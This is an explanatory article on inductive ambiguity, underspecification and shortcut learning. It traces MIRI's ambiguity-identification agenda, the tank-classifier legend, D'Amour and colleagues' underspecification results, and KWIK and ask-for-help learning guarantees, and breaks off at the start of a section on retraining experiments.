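# Underspecification and Shortcut Learning as Evidence of Inductive Ambiguity

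## What inductive ambiguity is and what its authors asked for

In machine learning, inductive ambiguity occurs when the training examples fit several interpretations of the task that lead to different answers on new cases. The term comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI. Between 2014 and 2016, MIRI's researchers asked how a learning system could detect such ambiguities and have a person resolve them, a problem they named inductive ambiguity identification. They argued mostly from thought experiments. By 2020, other machine-learning researchers with different concerns had documented two closely related faults in working systems, called underspecification and shortcut learning.

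### The tank classifier

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives MIRI's standard illustration, a story about tanks. In the story, the US army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did so well on so little training data that the researchers became suspicious. They found that all the pictures of Soviet tanks had been taken on a sunny day and all the pictures of American tanks on a cloudy one, and that the network was sorting the pictures by brightness.

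A *hypothesis* is one candidate rule from inputs to answers. At least two hypotheses fit the army's pictures: one is that bright pictures show Soviet tanks, the other that pictures with a certain shape of hull and turret do. Engineers normally check a trained model by its *held-out performance*, meaning its accuracy on unseen examples from the same source as the training data. This check can't distinguish the two rules, because held-out pictures from the same two days have the same weather, so both rules classify them all correctly. The brightness rule can fail after a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets later, such as a Soviet tank under cloud. Brightness is a *spurious cue*, a feature that predicts the label in training but is not what the label is about. A *shortcut* is a rule that relies on a spurious cue and so works only while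 the cue still predicts the label. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it select one fitting hypothesis over another. Taylor and colleagues expected classifiers to settle on very simple boundaries such as brightness. Researchers now call the tendency of trained networks to rely on the easiest predictive feature *simplicity bias*.

The army's network almost certainly never existed, at least not as people describe it. Taylor and colleagues credit the story to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, but the Dreyfus version, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks* (2015), is different. In it, the army wants to find tanks half hidden in a wood, the other pictures show the same wood empty, and the Dreyfuses call the story a "legend". The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many more versions, which differ on the decade, the country, the number of photographs, and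 whether the network relied on cloud, shadow or the way the film was developed.

The most likely origin of the story is a question from an audience member. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk in Los Angeles, about fifty years earlier, on a network for detecting tanks. He stood up and suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have checked whether he was right. The essay's best candidate for the research behind the talk is a 1964 paper by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall. The paper reports no such failure, and the team's image processing probably removed overall brightness anyway. The army then classified the project's final reports, so no later publication could correct the story.

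The tank story therefore illustrates the problem but is not evidence for it. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that this exact failure is unlikely today, because image classifiers usually train on large, varied collections, often with the brightness of each picture altered at random. It adds that if biased data regularly ruined real systems, people would cite those systems instead of a fiction. Taylor and colleagues report one better-sourced case. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them that his laboratory had once made its microscope slides of different kinds of bugs on different days, and that a classifier learned to tell the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides, which changed with the day. This is still an anecdote from a conversation, and the essay's objection is fair, so answering it requires documented cases.

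### From value learning to a named problem

MIRI came to the problem through its concern about smarter-than-human systems. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out a research agenda for making such systems pursue the goals that people intend. Writing those goals down in full looked hopeless to them, but perhaps a system could learn what people value from examples. Engineers already train systems to recognise cats this way, because writing down a rule for recognising cats is nearly hopeless too.

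Suppose the trainers label many scenes of happy people as good and many scenes of needless suffering as bad. The simplest rule that fits these labels may be that human-shaped things displaying happiness are good, and a powerful system with that rule might build great numbers of smiling animatronic dolls. The training set contains no evidence against this rule, because everything in it that looked like a happy person was one.

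Soares and Fallenstein turned this into a technical problem, which they called "ambiguity identification". The problem is how a system, given a training set and a model of the world, can find the dimensions that the training data neglect. They wanted the system to then generate queries, which are cases that resemble earlier training examples but differ along the neglected dimension. One such query would be a picture of a smiling doll with a request for a label. They noted that the problem also arises outside value learning but is especially important there.

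Soares (2015) discusses the same problem at more length in *The Value Learning Problem*. He argues that adding dolls to the training data may not be enough, because a training set that covers every dimension people can think of may still miss some that matter. He says these omissions will cluster where people find the answer too obvious to write down, so the system has to find the gaps itself.

The system also has to find the ambiguities that matter. Soares imagines one that takes in its labelled examples, spends a week asking its programmers about wind patterns, spends the next week asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether the happy human-shaped things need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. Each question identifies a real gap in the data. People find it obvious that brains matter more than wind, but nothing in the training set shows this. Any data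 set leaves an enormous number of things unspecified, so a learner that merely lists them is useless. Soares suggested studying how people learn concepts from a handful of examples. A reader's comment on *The Value Learning Problem* pointed out that research on human concept learning already treated ambiguity identification as a classic question.

### Finding the edge of one concept, or noticing two

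Computer scientists already had methods by which a learner chooses which examples a person should label, so it was reasonable to ask what MIRI's problem added. Yudkowsky (2015) gave the clearest answer in *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on the wiki Arbital, which covered AI alignment among other subjects.

In one version of the story, the tank pictures are sunny and the empty forests are cloudy. Brightness is a very simple concept, so a classifier will probably learn it first. If the classifier then selects cases for the user to label in the conventional way, it picks those nearest its boundary, which are images of middling brightness. The user sees a series of vague grey pixel fields, has no idea what is going on, and truthfully labels each one "not a tank". From these correct labels, the classifier learns that only quite sunny pictures count as tanks, which is a more exact version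 of the wrong rule.

Yudkowsky wanted a learner that would notice "more than one plausible idea that describes the boundary". A person looking at the same labelled pictures might see that the labels could mean tanks, sunny days or bright images, and would ask which was meant. If the question were awkward to put into words, the person could produce a new picture that would be labelled differently under the three ideas. Brightness is by far the simplest of the three concepts, but Yudkowsky did not want the learner to assume that the simplest concept is the intended one.

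In their own version of the story, Taylor and colleagues later suggested asking the user to label a picture of an American tank on a sunny day. That one label would rule out the brightness rule. But a learner will only choose that picture if its hypotheses include a rule about tanks. If they are all brightness rules with different thresholds, it will keep asking about grey pixels. So the distinction on the Arbital page depends largely on which hypotheses the learner has. The hard part comes before any question, when the learner has to get a second, really different hypothesis from data that the first one already explains.

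Yudkowsky listed some rough ideas for doing that. One was to look for features that the positive examples share but the learned concept leaves out. Another was to "blank out" the learned concept, train again, and see whether the algorithm could learn something substantially different. Researchers later built systems based on similar ideas, using *diverse-hypothesis training*, in which several models, or several output heads on one model, are trained to fit the same data but differ from one another. *Disambiguation* means choosing among the results with extra information, such as a few new labels.

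Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted that Yudkowsky had located the difficulty correctly. In a comment on the Arbital page, he wrote that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could probably predict what a person would say about two proposed ways of classifying a new image. On that view, the ability to spot the ambiguity more or less comes with general intelligence, and the remaining problem is getting the system to act on it by asking. Soares had similarly allowed that a system with a good enough model of people could work out that they care more about brains than about breezes, but he thought it would be hard to get the system to use that knowledge in exactly the right way. The disagreement matters for judging evidence from small image classifiers, which have no model of the person who labels their pictures.

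### The 2016 definition

MIRI (2016) announced in August of that year that it would split its research time between the 2014 agenda and a new one, led by Jessica Taylor, that started from the machine learning of the time. Inductive ambiguity identification was the first of the new agenda's eight topics. Taylor and colleagues defined it as the problem of training a system to detect and report cases where the training data leave the right classification "highly under-determined". The method had to be automatic and robust, and to query the user "only when necessary". In the tank example, a good classifier would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask for clarification.

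This definition also covers cases that involve no shortcut. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the written version of a talk Taylor gave in 2016, describes a classifier that is trained on house cats and dogs and then shown a wild cat. A person with some experience of the world would say that wild cats are cats, but the training set may not contain enough information to settle the question, so the classifier should report that the case is ambiguous. "House cat" and "cat" are both reasonable concepts, and the examples do not show which one the trainer had in mind.

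Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", because in safety-critical systems one small mistake can be catastrophic. They judged conformal prediction insufficient for this reason. It gives a set of candidate answers that contains the true one, say, 95% of the time. KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning already offered the kind of guarantee they wanted for simple sets of hypotheses. They also wanted methods that would keep working as systems became far more capable, which ruled out any method that depended on the system never discovering some fact.

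It is hard to build a system that avoids mistakes without burdening people with questions. Meeting only one of these demands is easy, because a system can avoid mistakes by referring every case to a person, or avoid burdening anyone by never asking.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) posed the same problem as MIRI in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, calling it "robustness to distributional change". A model trains on one distribution, p₀, with plenty of labels, and then works on another, p*, with few or none. They asked that it often perform well on p*, and that it detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. In their example, a cleaning robot learns on factory floors that harsh chemicals work, then applies that lesson in an office. They had also seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very badly on noisy ones, often while highly confident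 in their errors.

Taylor and colleagues conceded that "the underlying technical challenge is the same". The difference they named is mostly one of classification. MIRI counted cases where the data fail to fix the right reward as inductive ambiguity, while *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* put them under scalable oversight. The two also differ in emphasis. A model that happened to have a good inductive bias could do well on the test distribution p* without asking for help, which would satisfy a good part of what Amodei and colleagues wanted. It would not meet MIRI's definition, which is about detecting when the data leave a question open.

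MIRI's work on the problem soon stalled. In *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (2017), whose title uses the initials of the 2016 paper, Taylor wrote that progress had been slow and that her line of thinking on inductive ambiguity now seemed like a dead end, though she was not highly confident of that. She had chosen the agenda's problems because they looked important and plausibly solvable, but she had no strong intuition about how to solve them. They were also hard to study through theory alone, as she preferred to do, because it was often unclear what would count as a solution. The remaining approach was to run experiments, and most of the people who did so came from outside MIRI.

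### Underspecification, and when the data are to blame

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, supplied the concept of underspecification, which connects those experiments to MIRI's problem. They start from school algebra, where the equation x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, so someone who answers x = 3 and y = 7 has made a choice that the equation does not determine.

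In machine learning the corresponding object is the whole training procedure, or pipeline. It takes data from a distribution P and picks a predictor f out of some class F, roughly by making the expected error on P as small as it can:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P,

where ℓ measures how wrong the answer f(X) is when the true label is Y. Write F* for the set of predictors in F whose error is about as low as possible. The pipeline is *underspecified* if it could return many different members of F*. Held-out performance cannot separate them, since they all do equally well on fresh data from P. This does no harm as long as they also behave alike elsewhere. When they do not, the pipeline may return a bad one even though F* contains a good one, and an arbitrary detail can decide which. One such detail is the *random seed*, the number that fixes a training run's random choices,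 such as the starting weights and the order of the data. To see the differences, D'Amour and colleagues use *stress tests*, evaluations built to probe behaviour that held-out performance does not reveal.

Underspecification and inductive ambiguity overlap but are different. Inductive ambiguity concerns what the data leave undetermined, whereas underspecification concerns which models a given pipeline might return. A pipeline with a strong enough simplicity bias could learn brightness from the tank pictures on every run. Retraining it a hundred times would then reveal no disagreement, even though the pictures would be just as ambiguous. Varying the seed can therefore reveal ambiguity but cannot rule it out. D'Amour and colleagues call their method a conservative indicator.

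D'Amour and colleagues also separate two reasons why a model might rely on a spurious cue. One is structural conflict, where the best score on the training distribution requires the cue. Their example is a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things about the patient that no photograph shows, so the ink carries real information, and a model that didn't use it would score worse. But the model is meant to help with the diagnosis, before any ink is drawn. The other reason is ambiguity, where a sound rule would score as well as the shortcut and the training data lack the cases that would distinguish them. They think this is common in the settings where machine learning does best, because in many perception tasks the relevant features of the input are enough to recover the label.

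The tank story is a case of ambiguity because the shape of the hull would have classified the pictures as well as the brightness of the weather did. A small change would make the case structural. If some of the tanks had been too far away for anyone to tell their make, a rule based on brightness would have classified those pictures correctly, while a rule based on hull shape would have failed.

Structural conflict and underspecification have different observable effects. If structural conflict were the only problem, two models from the same pipeline should fail in the same way, because relying on the same cue would improve both models' scores. But D'Amour and colleagues report that models with equal held-out scores often behave very differently under stress tests.

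MIRI's remedy is also more limited under structural conflict than under ambiguity. When the data are ambiguous, a learner that looks for disagreement among the best-fitting hypotheses will find both the hull rule and the brightness rule, and can ask about them. Under structural conflict, the sound rule fits worse, so the learner may already have discarded it and have no hypothesis left that disagrees with the shortcut. It would need to accept hypotheses that fit less well, or use outside information, such as data from several environments where the cue is present in some and absent in others.

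### Three claims to test

MIRI's problem rests on three claims, and they do not stand or fall together:

1. Training data often leave choices open that matter once a system is in use.
2. Ordinary learners settle those choices without giving anyone notice.
3. It is possible to build a learner that finds the open choices and asks about them sparingly.

Data always leave choices open in a trivial sense, since any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules, most of them absurd. The claim has content only if the rules that real training might produce give different answers on cases people care about, which experiments can measure. Testing whether learners make these choices without warning requires looking at their confidence as well as their errors. If a model gave wrong answers under distribution shift but showed low confidence on exactly those inputs, it would be providing the warning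 MIRI wanted, and this would count against the claim.

Researchers could confirm everything MIRI wrote about ambiguous data and still find no way to build a learner that asks good questions, so that possibility needs separate evidence. They could also find that they rarely need such a learner, if broader training data resolved most of the important ambiguities before it had to ask. A test of the learner has to count its questions as well as its mistakes. It also has to check which questions come first, because the programmers in Soares's example will not spend two weeks answering questions about wind and elevation before reaching the one about brains.

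## What theory says about fitting the data and knowing when to ask

### Two epidemics with the same early curve

Training data can leave an important choice open even when they contain no errors and the learner has exactly the right kind of model. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, which divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R). The model has two unknown numbers: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. The number of infected people changes at the rate

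dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D,

where β(I/N)S counts new infections and I/D counts recoveries. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to (β − 1/D)I. Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal this rate, but they don't reveal β and D separately.

Suppose the counts grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, doubling about every three and a half days. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 fits these counts exactly as well as one with β = 0.7 and D = 2, because 0.3 − 1/10 and 0.7 − 1/2 both equal 0.2.

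To find how bad each epidemic gets, write s and i for the susceptible and infected shares of the population. The susceptible share changes at the rate ds/dt = −βis. Dividing di/dt by ds/dt removes time from the problem:

di/ds = −1 + 1/(βDs).

Starting from s ≈ 1 and i ≈ 0, this integrates to i = 1 − s + ln(s)/(βD). Infections peak when new infections exactly balance recoveries, which happens at s = 1/(βD). Substituting that value gives

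peak share = 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD).

For the ten-day disease, βD = 3 and the peak is 1 − 2.099/3, or about 30% of the population. For the two-day disease, βD = 1.4 and the peak is 1 − 1.336/1.4, or about 4.5%. The early data support both equally well, but in a city of a million people, about 300,000 would be infected at once at the peak of the first disease and about 45,000 at the peak of the second.

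D'Amour and colleagues simulated early case counts and fitted the two numbers by gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its error. The forecast depended on the starting value of D. Some pairs of values fitted the counts identically but produced peaks orders of magnitude apart. The same equations had generated the data, so a wrong model can't explain the difference.

Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside information, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus. In the example above, learning whether patients stay infectious for two days or ten would be enough. That is easy to find out once someone knows to ask. Anyone who can read the equation can see what to ask about, because each of its parameters has a stated meaning, which the parameters of a neural network lack.

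### Two networks with the same error

D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simplified neural network, called a random-feature model, which is simple enough for exact mathematics. It computes

f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx),

where W is a matrix of random weights that training never changes, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and θ is a list of weights that training does set. When the network has more neurons than there are training examples, infinitely many choices of θ fit the examples perfectly. The analysis uses the smallest of them, which is also the one that gradient descent reaches from a starting point of zero. The training rule and the true function (a simple linear one) stay the same throughout. Only the random draw of W varies, much as it would with a new random seed.

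The analysis covers the limit in which the numbers of examples, neurons and input dimensions grow in proportion. In that limit, networks built on any two draws of W have the same held-out error, but the functions they compute differ about as much as two functions with that error can. For any particular draw W₀, adding a certain small vector to every input roughly triples the error of the network built on W₀ but hardly affects a network built on an independent draw. Simulations with 80-dimensional inputs matched the calculated curves.

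The harmful shift is chosen using knowledge of W₀. Since the same shift barely affects an independent network, a shift chosen without looking at the weights would usually do little harm. So only experiments can settle whether ordinary changes in the world will make equally good models perform differently. The analysis does prove that each network can have its own weak direction, and that held-out error gives no information about that direction.

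### Why more of the same data does not help

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* that a bigger data set may not close the gap. Suppose two causal models agree on everything the data source will ever produce but disagree about 40% of possible interventions, where an intervention means setting part of the system by hand. A learner sees the same data whichever model is true, so it has to give the same answer in both cases. Its disagreements with the two models must add up to at least 40%, so for at least one of them it is wrong about at least 20% of interventions. In general, the learner's worst-case error is at least half the largest disagreement between models that fit the data. This bound doesn't depend on sample size, so more pictures of sunny Soviet tanks and cloudy American ones would not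 lower it.

More data helps with cases that are rare but possible. Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on pictures of three handwritten digits, one of which is a "pointer". The pointer selects the digit on the left if it is small and the digit on the right if it is large (5 or more), and the label records whether the selected digit is large. They coloured large digits close to red and small ones close to green, which made hue a perfect shortcut. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 such pictures made no errors on held-out pictures. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks disagreed with the shape-based labels for 26% of the edits. When one digit in ten had a random hue during training, this figure fell to 3% as the training set grew.

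### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

A learner that can't infer a missing fact might still detect that the fact is missing. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, give an example with three routes to a destination. The cost of each stretch of road depends on three known features with unknown weights, and a traveller learns the cost of a stretch by driving it. The traveller tries the middle route, which costs 13. An ordinary regression then finds weights that fit every cost seen so far and predicts 14 for each of the other two routes. So the traveller keeps taking the middle route and never learns that the top route costs only 12. A more careful method would check which costs follow from the ones already seen. It would rule out the bottom route, whose cost follows from them and is higher than 13, and try the top route once, because its cost can't be worked out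 from them.

Li and colleagues turned this idea into the KWIK framework. The learner starts with a class H of hypotheses, one of which is correct. In each round it receives an input and must either answer or output ⊥, meaning "I don't know". One inaccurate answer makes the run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen limit. After each ⊥, the learner sees the right label, possibly with noise. The number of ⊥s must also be bounded.

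KWIK's guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs, so new cases don't have to resemble old ones. This is why the framework suited MIRI. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets learning that the army uses a classifier and disguising their tanks as American ones. That would break any guarantee that relies on the training and test data being alike, but KWIK allows for it.

The simplest KWIK algorithm works when H is finite and the labels contain no noise. It keeps a *version space*, the set of hypotheses that agree with every label so far. If they all predict the same label for a new input, the algorithm outputs that label. If any two differ, it outputs ⊥, gets the true label, and deletes every hypothesis that predicted something else.

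The algorithm never gives a wrong answer. The correct hypothesis matches every label, so it always stays in the version space, and any unanimous prediction is therefore correct. The algorithm also requests at most |H| − 1 labels, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. It requests a label only when hypotheses in the version space disagree, so each requested label removes at least one of them. The version space starts with |H| hypotheses and never has fewer than one.

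Here is how this works on the tank pictures, with the Soviet tanks in sun and the American ones under cloud. Suppose the class contains four rules for calling a tank Soviet:

| Rule for "Soviet" | Soviet tank, sun | American tank, cloud | American tank, sun | Soviet tank, cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet hull | Soviet | American | American | Soviet |
| Bright picture | Soviet | American | Soviet | American |
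| Soviet hull and bright picture | Soviet | American | American | American |
| Soviet hull or bright picture | Soviet | American | Soviet | Soviet |

All four rules fit the training pictures, so the learner handles more pictures of those two kinds without help. When an American tank appears in sunshine, the rules disagree and the learner outputs ⊥. A person labels the tank American, which removes the "bright picture" rule and the "hull or bright" rule. The remaining two rules disagree on the next Soviet tank under cloud, and its label leaves only the hull rule. The learner has asked two questions, one fewer than the bound allows, and needs no more. Taylor and colleagues describe the same case with only two hypotheses, where one question is enough. Adding the "hull and bright" rule means that one question can eliminate the brightness rule but leave a rule that misses every Soviet tank under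 cloud, so the learner needs a second question to remove it.

Most hypothesis classes are too large to list. *Query by committee*, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky studied in 1992, uses a small group of hypotheses that all fit the labels and queries the cases on which they disagree. This is practical, but agreement within the committee doesn't prove that every hypothesis fitting the labels agrees, because one that disagrees may have been left out. Khanzadeh and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which gives a guarantee only if it covers every surviving model, not just a sample. A shared simplicity bias could also lead every committee member to rely on brightness.

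### When the right hypothesis is missing

The proof depends on *realizability*, the assumption that the class contains a correct hypothesis. Suppose the class contains only brightness rules with different thresholds. An American tank in full sun is brighter than every threshold, so all the rules classify it as Soviet, and the learner gives that wrong answer instead of outputting ⊥. It is never corrected, because a KWIK learner receives labels only when it outputs ⊥. Li and colleagues require the limit on questions to hold even when the class has no correct hypothesis, but they don't require accuracy in that case. The learner therefore stops asking while it is still wrong, and from the outside it looks the same as one that has finished learning.

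Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relaxed the assumption that the class contains a correct hypothesis, letting the best one be somewhat wrong. They found that learning could become much slower, even on simple problems. When the class contains a correct linear rule and the labels have no noise, a learner needs only as many labels as there are dimensions. Without a correct rule in the class, according to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. With thirty dimensions, a learner might therefore need thirty labels if the assumption holds and more than anyone could provide if it doesn't, and no one can check whether it holds for a real task.

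### The price of never being wrong

A learner may have to ask many questions even when the class contains the truth, and the number depends largely on how the class is built. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with n regular customers, one of whom starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 20 customers there are more than a million possible groups, and a learner that only memorised outcomes might have to ask about each one. But there are only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so the version-space method needs fewer than 380 questions.

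Other simple classes don't allow this reduction. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum consider a rule that is positive for exactly one n-bit string and negative for all others. A learner allowed one mistake can answer "negative" until it is wrong, which reveals the string. A learner allowed no mistakes must output ⊥ for every new string until the positive one turns up, which can take 2ⁿ − 1 questions, or 1,048,575 for n = 20.

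Sayedi and colleagues then calculated how many questions a learner saves if it is allowed a few mistakes. In their basic method for one mistake, the learner counts how many surviving hypotheses are in the minority on each input. If there are fewer than √|H|, it gives the majority's answer. Otherwise it asks. Each question therefore removes at least √|H| hypotheses, and if a majority answer is wrong, fewer than √|H| hypotheses remain. A refined version needs about √(2|H|) questions. For a million hypotheses, this lowers the limit from 999,999 questions with no mistakes allowed to about 1,400. With k mistakes the limit is (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)), or 300 questions for two mistakes and a million hypotheses.

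Allowing one mistake in order to ask fewer questions is a very good trade for a spam filter. It is much less useful for the safety-critical systems Taylor and colleagues had in mind, where that one mistake might be the catastrophe. It therefore matters whether some mistakes do more harm than others. If most are minor, a learner could save its questions for the cases where an error would be serious.

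### Asking for help when some mistakes are final

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies that possibility. In its model, an agent faces T inputs in a row. For each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the chance of getting through the whole sequence safely. The goal is for the agent to be nearly as safe as the mentor while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

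Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible in general. Their construction divides the inputs into many small sections and lets the right action in each vary independently, so asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. If the agent asks rarely, most inputs fall in sections it has never asked about, and it has to guess. Each wrong guess adds only a tiny risk, but these risks accumulate, and as T grows the total risk approaches certainty, even though the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

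The agent can succeed under two assumptions. First, the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too flexible, as measured by its VC dimension or Littlestone dimension. (With the VC dimension, the inputs also must not be concentrated on a few points.) Second, copying what the mentor did on a similar input is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. This is called *local generalization*, and it means the loss from copying is at most L times the distance between the two inputs, for some constant L. The agent mostly follows a standard learning method that gives more weight to policies that have matched the mentor. It also asks the mentor for help at random now and then, and whenever the current input is far from every stored example in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take.

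Under these assumptions, the added risk of catastrophe and the rate of asking both go to zero, but the convergence can be extremely slow. For inputs with n dimensions, the bound on added risk after T steps shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring constants and logarithms. It falls to 1% after about a million steps with one dimension, and after about 10⁴² steps with ten. The bound on the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), so over a million steps it is about 100,000 with one dimension and about 720,000 with ten. These are upper limits, so an actual run might do much better.

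Local generalization also moves much of the original problem into the choice of distance measure. If the distance between two tank pictures mostly reflects their brightness, a sunny American tank is very close to the sunny Soviet ones, and the agent won't ask about it. Unless the measure puts American and Soviet tanks far apart, the constant L has to be very large, which makes the guarantee very weak. Choosing a measure that separates hulls from weather is not obviously easier than thinking of the hull hypothesis.

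Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Plaut and colleagues show that if every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent could not succeed even for classes of limited flexibility. MIRI wanted a system that eventually makes "zero significant mistakes", and the word "significant" is essential because this guarantee keeps mistakes small but doesn't eliminate them.

An agent could avoid catastrophe by doing nothing, so safety alone doesn't make it useful. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee to agents that also have to earn reward, in worlds where actions can have permanent effects and no one resets the agent. They give the example of two unmarked actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent can't tell them apart by experiment without risking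 low reward forever, but it can find out by asking the mentor once. Earlier guarantees of this type, by Kosoy and by Maillard and colleagues, assumed a finite number of situations, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one. The 2025 result allows infinitely many, but it still relies on local generalization, and the bound still gets much worse as the number of dimensions rises.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

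Bayesian learners instead handle ambiguity by assigning a probability to each hypothesis and updating it as data arrive. Taylor and colleagues note that a Bayesian tank classifier could automatically become uncertain about sunny American tanks if it had a variable for how much light levels matter. The main difficulty is giving it the right variables.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent of this kind that acts in the world. The agent keeps its most probable models of the world, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, say 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case expected result across those models. If one of the factory-trained cleaning robot's plausible models predicted that a harsh chemical would ruin an office carpet, the robot would avoid the chemical without establishing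 whether that model was right, whereas a KWIK learner would stop to ask.

An agent this cautious might never try anything, so Cohen and Hutter also give it a mentor. At each step, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities. It hands over control if the mentor's expected performance in that world exceeds the agent's pessimistic estimate of its own by more than a random margin, or if that estimate is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the chance of handing over control falls to zero.

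They also prove that, for any event in a chosen, very broad class, the designers can make the agent cautious enough that, with probability as high as the designers like, it will never be the first to cause that event. The designers don't have to be able to describe the event. The mentor can still cause it, and the theorem doesn't rule out the agent repeating what the mentor has done.

The realizability assumption remains: the agent's set of models must include the true world, and its set of mentor models must include the mentor. Cohen and Hutter make this almost harmless by allowing a set so broad that it covers essentially every computable world. They accept that no computer could carry out the calculations for such a set. But a set small enough to search may leave out the true world or the mentor.

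### Choosing the cheapest test

The learners described so far wait for difficult cases to arrive, whereas Khanzadeh and colleagues' method, Interventional Separation Selection, searches for them. It starts with all the candidate causal models that fit the observations and finds the lowest-cost intervention for which two of them predict different outcomes. It carries out that intervention on the real system, discards the models that predicted the wrong outcome, and repeats until no intervention below a set cost can separate the remaining models. If the true model was among the candidates, every remaining model correctly predicts the outcome of every permitted intervention below that cost. For a finite set of candidates, the number of interventions is at most one less than the number of candidates, for the same reason as in the KWIK proof. Finding the lowest-cost intervention can be very hard,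 because even deciding whether a separating intervention exists below a given cost is an NP-complete problem, and no fast general method is known for such problems.

The researchers tested the method on 18 small networks trained on the coloured digits. The network was the "real system", and the candidates were accounts of whether it responded to shape, hue or some mixture of the two. Each test recoloured a digit or swapped it for another. On average, the method needed 13.6 edits per picture to certify a network's behaviour within the cost limit. Whenever the true account was among the candidates, every certificate held for all permitted edits.

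Three of the networks had an extra pathway that none of the candidate accounts included. When the researchers allowed interventions on the networks' internal units, 97% of the runs with the larger cost limit ended in a false certificate. The method tests only where the candidates disagree, and they were all wrong in the same way about what one internal unit did. Twenty randomly chosen checks exposed 69% of the false certificates. This is the same failure as in the brightness-threshold example, but here it was measured. It suggests that choosing some questions at random is an easy precaution, because a learner that asks only where its hypotheses disagree can't discover what they have all missed.

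### What carries over to neural networks

The negative results are the easiest to apply to neural networks. Khanzadeh and colleagues' lower bound on error holds for any learner that only observes, so it covers neural networks of every size. The random-feature analysis covers a real but simplified type of network.

The guarantee for learners that ask, a limit of |H| − 1 questions, is too weak to be useful for large networks, since a network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 possible settings. Large networks can also fit almost any set of labels, so for nearly every new picture, some setting of the weights fits the training data but gives a different answer from the others. A learner that answered only when all of these settings agreed would have to ask almost every time. To ask less often, it has to treat some fitting hypotheses as more plausible than others, which requires an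 inductive bias that the KWIK proof doesn't supply.

One could apply KWIK to just the last layer of a network, treating the earlier layers as a fixed source of features. The last layer is linear, and Li and colleagues report a method for linear functions with noisy labels. Its bound on the number of questions grows roughly as d³/ε⁴, where d is the number of features and ε is the permitted error. With 1,000 features and an error of 0.1, the bound is about 10¹³ questions. The correct rule would also have to be linear in those features, and if the earlier layers had discarded the shape of the hull, more questions would not recover it.

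Plaut and colleagues' 2024 algorithm has a similar difficulty. Its VC-dimension version keeps a separate weight for each of up to (41/ε)^d policies, where d is now the VC dimension and ε sets how finely the policies cover the class. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is more than 10³⁶ policies, and even a modest network has a VC dimension far above 10. The algorithm's rule of asking when an input is far from anything familiar is easy to add to a neural network, using any available detector of unusual inputs, but the proof doesn't cover that use. Khanzadeh and colleagues did run their full method on neural networks, to audit what trained networks had learned. They built those networks so that a single unit in each held the information it had extracted about a digit, whereas ordinary networks spread such information over many units.

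Researchers still treat the general question as open. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls for principled methods that would let an AI system decline unsafe or low-confidence cases. These methods would have to guarantee that the system's overseer still learns as much as possible and that the overall loss stays bounded.

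## Experiments that retrain the same model with a new random seed

The random-feature analysis shows that two equally accurate networks can have different weaknesses, but it uses a shift chosen to hurt one of them. D'Amour and colleagues also looked for such differences in full-sized models, under shifts that might occur in real use. They retrained the same model with new random seeds and checked what changed.

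### The protocol

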